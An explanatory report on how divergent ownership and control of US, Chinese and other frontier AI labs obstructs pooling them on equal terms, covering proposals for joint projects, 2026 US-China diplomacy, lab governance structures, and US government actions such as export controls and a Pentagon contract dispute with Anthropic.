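# How Unequal Ownership of American, Chinese and European AI Labs Obstructs Pooling Them on Equal Terms

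## What pooling frontier labs on equal terms would mean

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI in the United States or DeepSeek in China. These labs compete, and their governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. Some scholars have proposed replacing part of that competition with a shared international project. Pooling labs means putting them, or their staff, models, computing power or money, under one jointly governed project. Pooling on equal terms means that every party has the same formal rights and obligations.

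Suppose that Washington and Beijing sign such an agreement, and each promises to bring in one lab within a year. Both labs belong to their founders and investors, though some of the Chinese lab's money may come from the state. Washington can influence the American lab only from outside, through contracts, export rules and legislation, whereas the Communist Party can influence a company in other ways, even without holding shares. The two governments would therefore have to do different things to keep the same promise, and one might fail where the other succeeded. Europe is different again, because much of what it could offer is computing power that public bodies paid for.

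### What a government could hand over

Handing over a lab could mean transferring its shares or its model weights. Shares carry legal title to the company and a claim on its profits. A government that holds none would have to buy or seize them before it could pass them on. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can copy them like any other file, so a lab that gives them away still has them.

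Computing power, by contrast, can serve only one party at a time, so every hour a chip spends on the joint project is an hour lost to someone else. A lab may also rent its chips from a cloud company, in which case its shareholders could give the project everything they own and still not give it the chips. Staff are harder still to pool, because they can resign and take with them much of the knowledge of how to train a model. Governments have the right to promise only their own money. A pledge to share future research is only as reliable as the project's power over the people who will do it.

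Owning a lab does not always bring control of it, meaning the power to decide what it does. In a company with 100 shares, the founder might hold 10 shares that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder would then have 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, and could outvote everybody else, although nine tenths of the profits would belong to other people. A government that holds no shares but decides whether the company may buy advanced chips also has some control. A treaty that dealt only with share ownership would not cover the founder's extra votes or the government's power over chip purchases.

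### A merged US-Chinese lab

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, argue for merging an American lab with a Chinese one. They start from the danger of losing an AI race. If the winner gains unassailable military dominance, the loser could be annihilated in a war, so a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

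In their view, disarmament, the usual remedy for arms races, fits AI badly. Building fewer missiles frees money for housing or hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and growth that the same models would have brought. Unlike missiles, though, models can be copied for almost nothing, so the leader could erase its lead at any time by sending the laggard a file.

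Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody would believe a simple promise to share models, because either country could build a better one in secret and send its rival an inferior one. They propose making the shared lab the best in the world. As long as it stays at the frontier, each government knows that it has the best model available, because it has access to everything the lab makes.

Goldstein and Salib imagine two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, merging their talent, knowledge and intellectual property under the name "OpenSeek". The lab would offer the highest pay, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it so that it could quickly build the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's political context and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing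 power that runs a finished model, roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib call this perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan. They have good reason to include it, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model.

The credibility argument is sound but incomplete. Governments would no longer have to check whether the other side had shared its best model, but they would have to check whether the joint lab was still better than every lab outside it, including any secret one. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talent to keep it ahead. But most American AI investment comes from companies and private investors rather than the government, and they could keep funding OpenSeek's competitors.

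Goldstein and Salib do not say who would own the merged firm, what OpenAI's investors would receive, who would appoint the directors, or whether the two parent companies would continue separately. They also do not say how two governments that own neither company would get them to merge. The closest they come is to remark that frontier AI needs so much capital that state-level investors might eventually be necessary anyway.

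### An allied project that leaves China out

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project with narrower membership, a public-private partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. (The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, his models for two other institutions.) The allies would include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies he lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and the chip firms NVIDIA, ASML and TSMC.

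His starting point is cost. He estimates that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, and that the data centre for it would take hundreds of billions of dollars. The project would grow in five stages:

1. The member states agree on a pilot, commit capital and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
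2. The pilot project builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model on it, with strict testing and security.
3. If that goes well, the members pay for a larger cluster and a larger model, and decide again at each new generation.
4. The project folds in the remaining private and national frontier projects.
5. The project makes agreements with adversaries, chiefly on monitoring and verification.

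The fourth stage matters most for pooling. Chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps at some point only, to the partnership. Belfield would not ban private labs from training frontier models, and a lab that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's own. Like the chip licence above, this is control without ownership. Belfield prefers it because, he argues, nationalising the labs at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, while expropriation would meet strong legal and political opposition. He wants companies to take part willingly because they can still make a profit.

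He ranks the allied project against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a harmful race with rivals. A national project would be the most secure against theft, followed by the allied one, but would come last on peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. Private projects come last on legitimacy, security and safety, and first only on feasibility, because several already exist. The allied project is the least feasible of the three.

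These are one researcher's judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an open debate. The poor mark for feasibility matters most, because the other six properties are of little use if nobody can set up the project. The ranking does not include a US-Chinese project.

Belfield calls such a project "neither feasible nor desirable". People often describe joint AI projects as a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but he thinks the comparison fails here. Rivals can work together at CERN because its basic science has few military uses, whereas frontier AI has large ones. He judges the risk of espionage and model theft from including an adversary to be unacceptably high. He points to Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union even though he was a citizen of an allied country, Britain. Belfield would rather put the computing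 clusters on American soil under American security and use the project to reassure China without including it, for example by sharing redacted test results.

Goldstein and Salib write that leaks between the two countries' researchers are a "feature", because the joint lab is meant to help both sides advance together. That is a fair answer for the lab's own models, which both sides would already have a right to. But it does not cover secrets from outside the lab. American researchers would arrive knowing things about other American labs, chips or military programmes that Washington never agreed to share, and the same would be true of Chinese researchers.

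Belfield rules out a joint US-Chinese project because the two countries are rivals, and none of his reasons concerns who owns the labs. The danger of espionage would be just as great if both governments fully owned their national champions. He does see ownership as a problem among allies, but he thinks governments can use profits and chip sales to get around it.

### Four meanings of "equal"

Belfield acknowledges that his proposed partnership would be unequal. He considers decision by consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, as at the International Monetary Fund, but concludes that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others. Goldstein and Salib do want equality, but mainly in what comes out of the lab, namely access to the model and the power to run it. They leave open what each side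 would put in and who would make the decisions. "Equal" could mean at least four things here.

Equal votes would give each party the same say in the project's decisions. With only two parties, each would have a veto, and the project would stop whenever they disagreed.

Equal shares would give each party the same portion of the project's legal title and profits. Someone would then have to decide who "the American party" is. If the US government takes the American share, the lab's shareholders will want compensation. If the shareholders keep it, the government will have signed a treaty that gives it no property. Equal shares also don't guarantee equal votes, as the example of the founder with 10 of 100 shares shows.

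Equal capability would mean that each side contributes as much as the others in models, staff and computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but there is no agreed way to measure the worth of a research team or to say how many chips would make up for a weaker team.

Equal loss of control would mean that each party gives up the same amount of power over its lab. This is the hardest of the four to measure, and it is where the differences in ownership matter most. Under identical terms, a government that could already direct its lab gives up much of that power when the lab moves into a joint project, while a government that could not gives up very little and may even gain a say it did not have before. In the second case, the founders and investors bear the loss.

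These meanings conflict when the labs are unequal. If each side gets half the votes and half the shares, the owners of the stronger lab give up value, and how much depends on the gap between the labs. If votes follow contributions, the votes are unequal. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan is named after a satellite consortium that worked this way, with members voting according to their investment.

### Where US-China diplomacy stands

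The American and Chinese governments are discussing AI risks, warnings and testing, but not pooling. Nothing they have announced would merge labs or share model weights or computing power.

In September 2026 China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They match closely, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence",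 Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side made clear which incidents would call for a warning.

The remark that comes closest to pooling was made by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 23 October. He said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to "jointly develop and govern" AI well, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He then spoke of common rules and standards but did not mention a joint lab.

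The American plans were more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers Bessent's speech, also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

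Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and the agreement fell far short of splitting inference compute in half. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open afterwards.

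The summit's most specific result concerned military AI. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

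## Who owns and controls the American labs

The US government owns none of the five leading American labs, and OpenAI is the only one that is neither listed on the stock market nor part of a listed company. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are parts of Alphabet and Meta, which listed years ago. ArcaMax reported in June that Elon Musk's xAI is part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which went public that month.

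At four of the five labs, founders can outvote all the other shareholders, much like a founder who owns 10 of 100 shares but holds most of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic also each let a body with a public mission choose all or most of their directors. Anyone who wanted to move either lab into a joint project would have to persuade people who do not stand to profit from the sale.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

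The Foundation's control comes from its powers over the company rather than the size of its holding. It appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a new model, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The restructuring gave it 26 per cent of the shares and a warrant, a right to receive more if the company's value reaches a set level, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* puts Microsoft's share at about 27 per cent. Microsoft therefore has a larger claim on profits than the Foundation, but it cannot appoint or remove directors or halt a release.

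Both percentages date from October 2025, and OpenAI has sold more shares since, so each is probably lower now. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and the rest in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer cites, argued before the deal that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. A stake that large would have made the Foundation richer, but it already had the power to choose the board.

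OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June while remaining "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. It had also lowered its fundraising targets, to a maximum of $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

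### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes its governance as "novel", and the novel part is how it separates rights to profits from voting rights.

Ordinary investors can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote. The other 50.1 per cent belongs to a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits and which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes follow the public's. If fewer than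 three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, the share disappears.

The founders control the election of only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special share but have no financial stake in the company, chooses the other four. Four of the five trustee posts are filled, and the trustees themselves appoint new members. Lichtenberg lists the current trustees as Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

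Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Their Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no general vote. Google therefore has a large stake in a competitor to its own lab but no say in who runs it. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, regards such stakes as hedges and suspects that the technology companies avoid controlling positions only because these would "raise red flags".

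### Labs inside larger companies

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them just over half of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta through the same kind of share. All three men have a far smaller share of the profits than of the votes.

SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion when it listed, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, where he holds most of the votes.

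| Lab | Status in December 2026 | Main holders | Who chooses the board | Special voting rights | Public-benefit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, planning to list in 2027 | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation appoints and removes directors | Yes |
| Anthropic | Listed | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Trust elects four directors, shareholders three | Founders' single share has 50.1% of the general vote | Yes |
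| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders | Page and Brin have just over half the votes | No |
| Meta's AI unit | Part of a listed company | Meta | Meta's shareholders | Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | No |
| xAI | Part of a listed company | SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders | Musk has most of the votes | No |

### Whose consent a transfer would need

Suppose the US government has promised to contribute all of Anthropic to a joint project. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its directors must approve a merger or a sale of substantially all its assets, and then holders of a majority of the voting shares must agree.

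The trust chose four of Anthropic's seven directors, so Washington would probably have to win them over first. The company's public-benefit duty might help. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. Anthropic's directors may also consider humanity's long-term benefit, and could argue that a safer international project served it. They could also cite that benefit as a reason to refuse, if they thought the project would be careless or a rival government would misuse the models.

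The shareholder vote would come next, and the founders can decide it alone. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". The founders would be hard to tempt with money. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake.

So the founders and the trust's directors can each block a transfer. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, so a government negotiating over several years might start with the founders and finish with the trust.

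A joint project that took over Anthropic would also take over its spending commitments. The company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. If the project refused these commitments, it would get the model weights and the staff but not the computers they need.

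Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares when it listed. Google is still committed to providing up to $10 billion if certain conditions are met, and AMD up to $2.5 billion as it delivers chips. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their non-voting shares do not, but adds that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Similarly, loans commonly let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower changes hands. Several of these companies could make a transfer very expensive, even though none has a formal vote on it.

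The owners of a lab cannot transfer its staff along with it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had every legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. Employees of a lab that was joining an international project could also threaten to leave, and they would have more reason to do so if the project replaced their shares with a public salary.

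### How the chain differs at the other labs

The OpenAI Foundation can replace directors who refuse a transfer. This gives it more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has, because no founder at OpenAI elects a separate group of directors. But shareholders would still have to vote on the transfer afterward, and if votes are counted by shares, the Foundation has only about a quarter of them. It would need other shareholders' support, most obviously Microsoft's.

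The Foundation is also a charity. Its directors could decide that a joint project would serve its mission better than a company does, but they could not simply give away an asset worth more than $100 billion. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, reviewed the 2025 restructuring before it took effect and could go to court over a transfer that gave the charity too little in return.

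Even if Microsoft were outvoted, it would still have contractual rights to OpenAI's models and revenue. Under the terms of October 2025, it may use the models until 2032, including any that the two companies agree amount to AGI, and it receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If a joint project absorbed OpenAI, an American company would therefore already be entitled to use OpenAI's models. A Chinese partner would be unlikely to consider those terms equal, so Washington would have to buy Microsoft out or persuade it to give up its rights.

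Far fewer people would have to approve a transfer at Alphabet or Meta. The AI division is not substantially all of either company's assets, so the board could probably transfer it without a shareholder vote, and the founders have enough votes to replace a board that disagreed with them. Few people could stop Zuckerberg from handing over Meta's AI unit, and no other group of shareholders could force him to do it. Separating the lab in practice would be harder, because Google uses the same models, chips and data centres for its search engine and other products, and somebody would have to decide which of them belonged to the lab.

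The Foundation and the trust thus affect how hard consent is to obtain, which a count of the required consents doesn't show. A buyer with enough money can usually acquire an ordinary company, because its shareholders want the highest price. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a high price, and the Foundation's directors are accountable for its mission. The US government might find them easier to persuade than investors if the project looked safe, and impossible to persuade if it did not. It is hard to guess whether Anthropic's trustees would favor a merger with a Chinese lab. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and two of its four members have worked in national security for part of their careers.

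Cost would still be an obstacle to nationalising the labs. Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a fund of its own. At the 20 November share price, that implies the whole company is worth about $1.5 trillion. With OpenAI at its target price, the two labs would cost around $2.7 trillion, so Belfield's warning that nationalisation would cost trillions holds even if it covered only these two.

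### Foreign governments among the shareholders

These companies are only loosely "private", because several of their investors belong to foreign states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. Two months later, xAI named MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman among its investors. In September 2025, Anthropic took money from Qatar's fund and from GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. GIC jointly led Anthropic's $30 billion round the following February.

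States can also gain a stake in a lab through a sale the lab did not start. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8 per cent of Anthropic, and FTX's administrators sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. The largest buyer was a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. When Anthropic listed, an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC was among the companies that bought its non-voting shares. Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC.

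None of this gives Abu Dhabi, Singapore or Taipei control of a lab. At Anthropic, the founders would outvote even a very large holder of Class A shares, and at OpenAI the Foundation chooses the board. But these governments own property that a transfer would take away. They could demand compensation and raise the matter with Washington as allies or trading partners, which a pension fund cannot do. The parties to a merger of an American and a Chinese lab would have to settle whether Gulf states kept their share of the profits in a project they had not joined. These governments have more influence through the money they could still invest than through their votes, since a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars a year has reason to keep its richest investors content.

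### Washington as a shareholder

In June 2026 the US government began to discuss owning part of the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that it take 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that days later, on 5 June, President Trump confirmed that his officials were also considering stakes, and spoke of "pieces" that the companies could give to the American public. Trump also said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects the idea to unease about AI among Trump's voters and names xAI as a third possible target.

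Deutscher, citing CNBC, writes that the White House had been talking to Altman for more than a year about a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares and a public fund would pass the returns on to American households. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting the leading AI companies each give 5 per cent to US sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

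By mid-July a government stake in OpenAI was still a proposal. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), co-host Sebastian Mallaby gave Altman's explanation, that Americans should share in the gains from AI, and then some less flattering ones, such as winning government contracts or Trump's friendship. When Anthropic listed, it put about 5 per cent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, so they went to a cause the company had chosen rather than to the Treasury. These Class N shares carry no general vote.

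At OpenAI's target valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, but it would not let the government appoint a director, because the Foundation appoints them. At Anthropic, the government could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose the general vote by 49.9 to 50.1. Even the 50 per cent stake that Sanders wants would not be enough to win that vote unless Congress also rewrote the voting rights.

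Washington's largest stake in a company suggests that it has not insisted on control in such deals. Jonathan Hillman, a guest on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, and his team have tracked 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion, the largest of them in the chip maker Intel. The government owns 10 per cent of Intel and is its largest shareholder, but Intel described the holding as passive when it announced the deal in 2025. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

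Washington demanded more control over US Steel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm in 2025, Washington required a golden share, a small holding with special rights, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in OpenAI could let Washington stop a transfer but not carry one out, because a veto can only block decisions.

A profit-sharing stake might even make pooling harder. If American households received a yearly payment from OpenAI's profits, a president who folded the company into an international project would cost households as well as investors money, and would have to explain why the payments had shrunk or stopped.

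## What Washington has been able to get from its labs

The US government owned no part of the leading labs in 2025 and 2026, but it still made demands of them. It ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two models, asked several labs to let officials test new models before release, and told Anthropic to supply its model to the military without conditions. A joint project would involve all three kinds of demand, because its members would want to restrain outside labs, inspect what each side had and see the promised resources handed over.

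### Forbidding: the Fable 5 order

On Friday 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were now under export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it had to switch the models off for everyone, including Americans, and did so that night. Its less powerful models stayed available.

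An official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. According to Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a narrow way round Fable 5's limits on certain cybersecurity tasks and had sent no detailed written support for their position. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

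The legal basis for the order was the Commerce Department's general power over exports. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of that power in this way. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, called it unprecedented (Egan, 2026). The government did not publish the letter, which makes its legal strength hard to judge.

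The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). During the 18 days the order lasted, Washington got the pause it had failed to get by asking. Anthropic worked with officials on the review and kept its weights, staff and ownership.

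The same power could also obstruct pooling. Chinese researchers at a lab like OpenSeek would need access to American models, which Lutnick's letter forbade. Washington could license the project, but a Chinese partner would know that a commerce secretary had once cut off every foreign user in a single evening.

### Inspecting: testing by consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order*. At least four of the five leading labs had therefore agreed to let officials examine their models early.

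On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which builds on the same idea. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) calls the framework voluntary but thinks it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. The procedure works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury.
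2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the whole delay can exceed 30 days, because public release usually comes after partners have had access. The law firm Linklaters gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to set up the access framework.

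The government settled for less than it had considered asking for. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). TechYes reports that Trump postponed signing a previous version because he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China. The final text states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

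The labs gave up little by agreeing to inspection, so their consent was easier to get than it would be for a transfer. Officials can test a model by sending it questions, without holding a copy of the weights, and the lab still decides when to release the model. Such tests could help a joint project establish how good a lab's model was, but they would not give the project any right to it.

All this may no longer be entirely voluntary. Lutnick's letter arrived ten days after Trump signed the order and followed Anthropic's refusal to pause a release. The stated reason for the letter was a jailbreak rather than a refusal to be tested, so the episode does not prove that a lab must accept inspection. But any lab thinking of turning officials away now has a recent example of what officials can do when a lab refuses a request.

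### Handing over: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, and the military liked it. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

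The quarrel began that autumn over a plan to put Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

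The Pentagon already had Claude running on military systems, where Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what officers asked it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon was demanding permission to use Claude without them. This was a far smaller demand than asking for Anthropic's shares, staff or future research.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that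 Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

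Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The first law, section 3252, covers defence contracts. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could exclude a company from all federal contracts, according to Lawfare. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose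 workings outsiders cannot read. The law gave Hegseth no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic altogether. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the 2018 law, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that after Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals judges the designations were distinct actions and its loss in California therefore did not settle their case.

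On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a security risk covered by the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and in practice they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

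On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

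The Pentagon never got the two restrictions removed, but it did get other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

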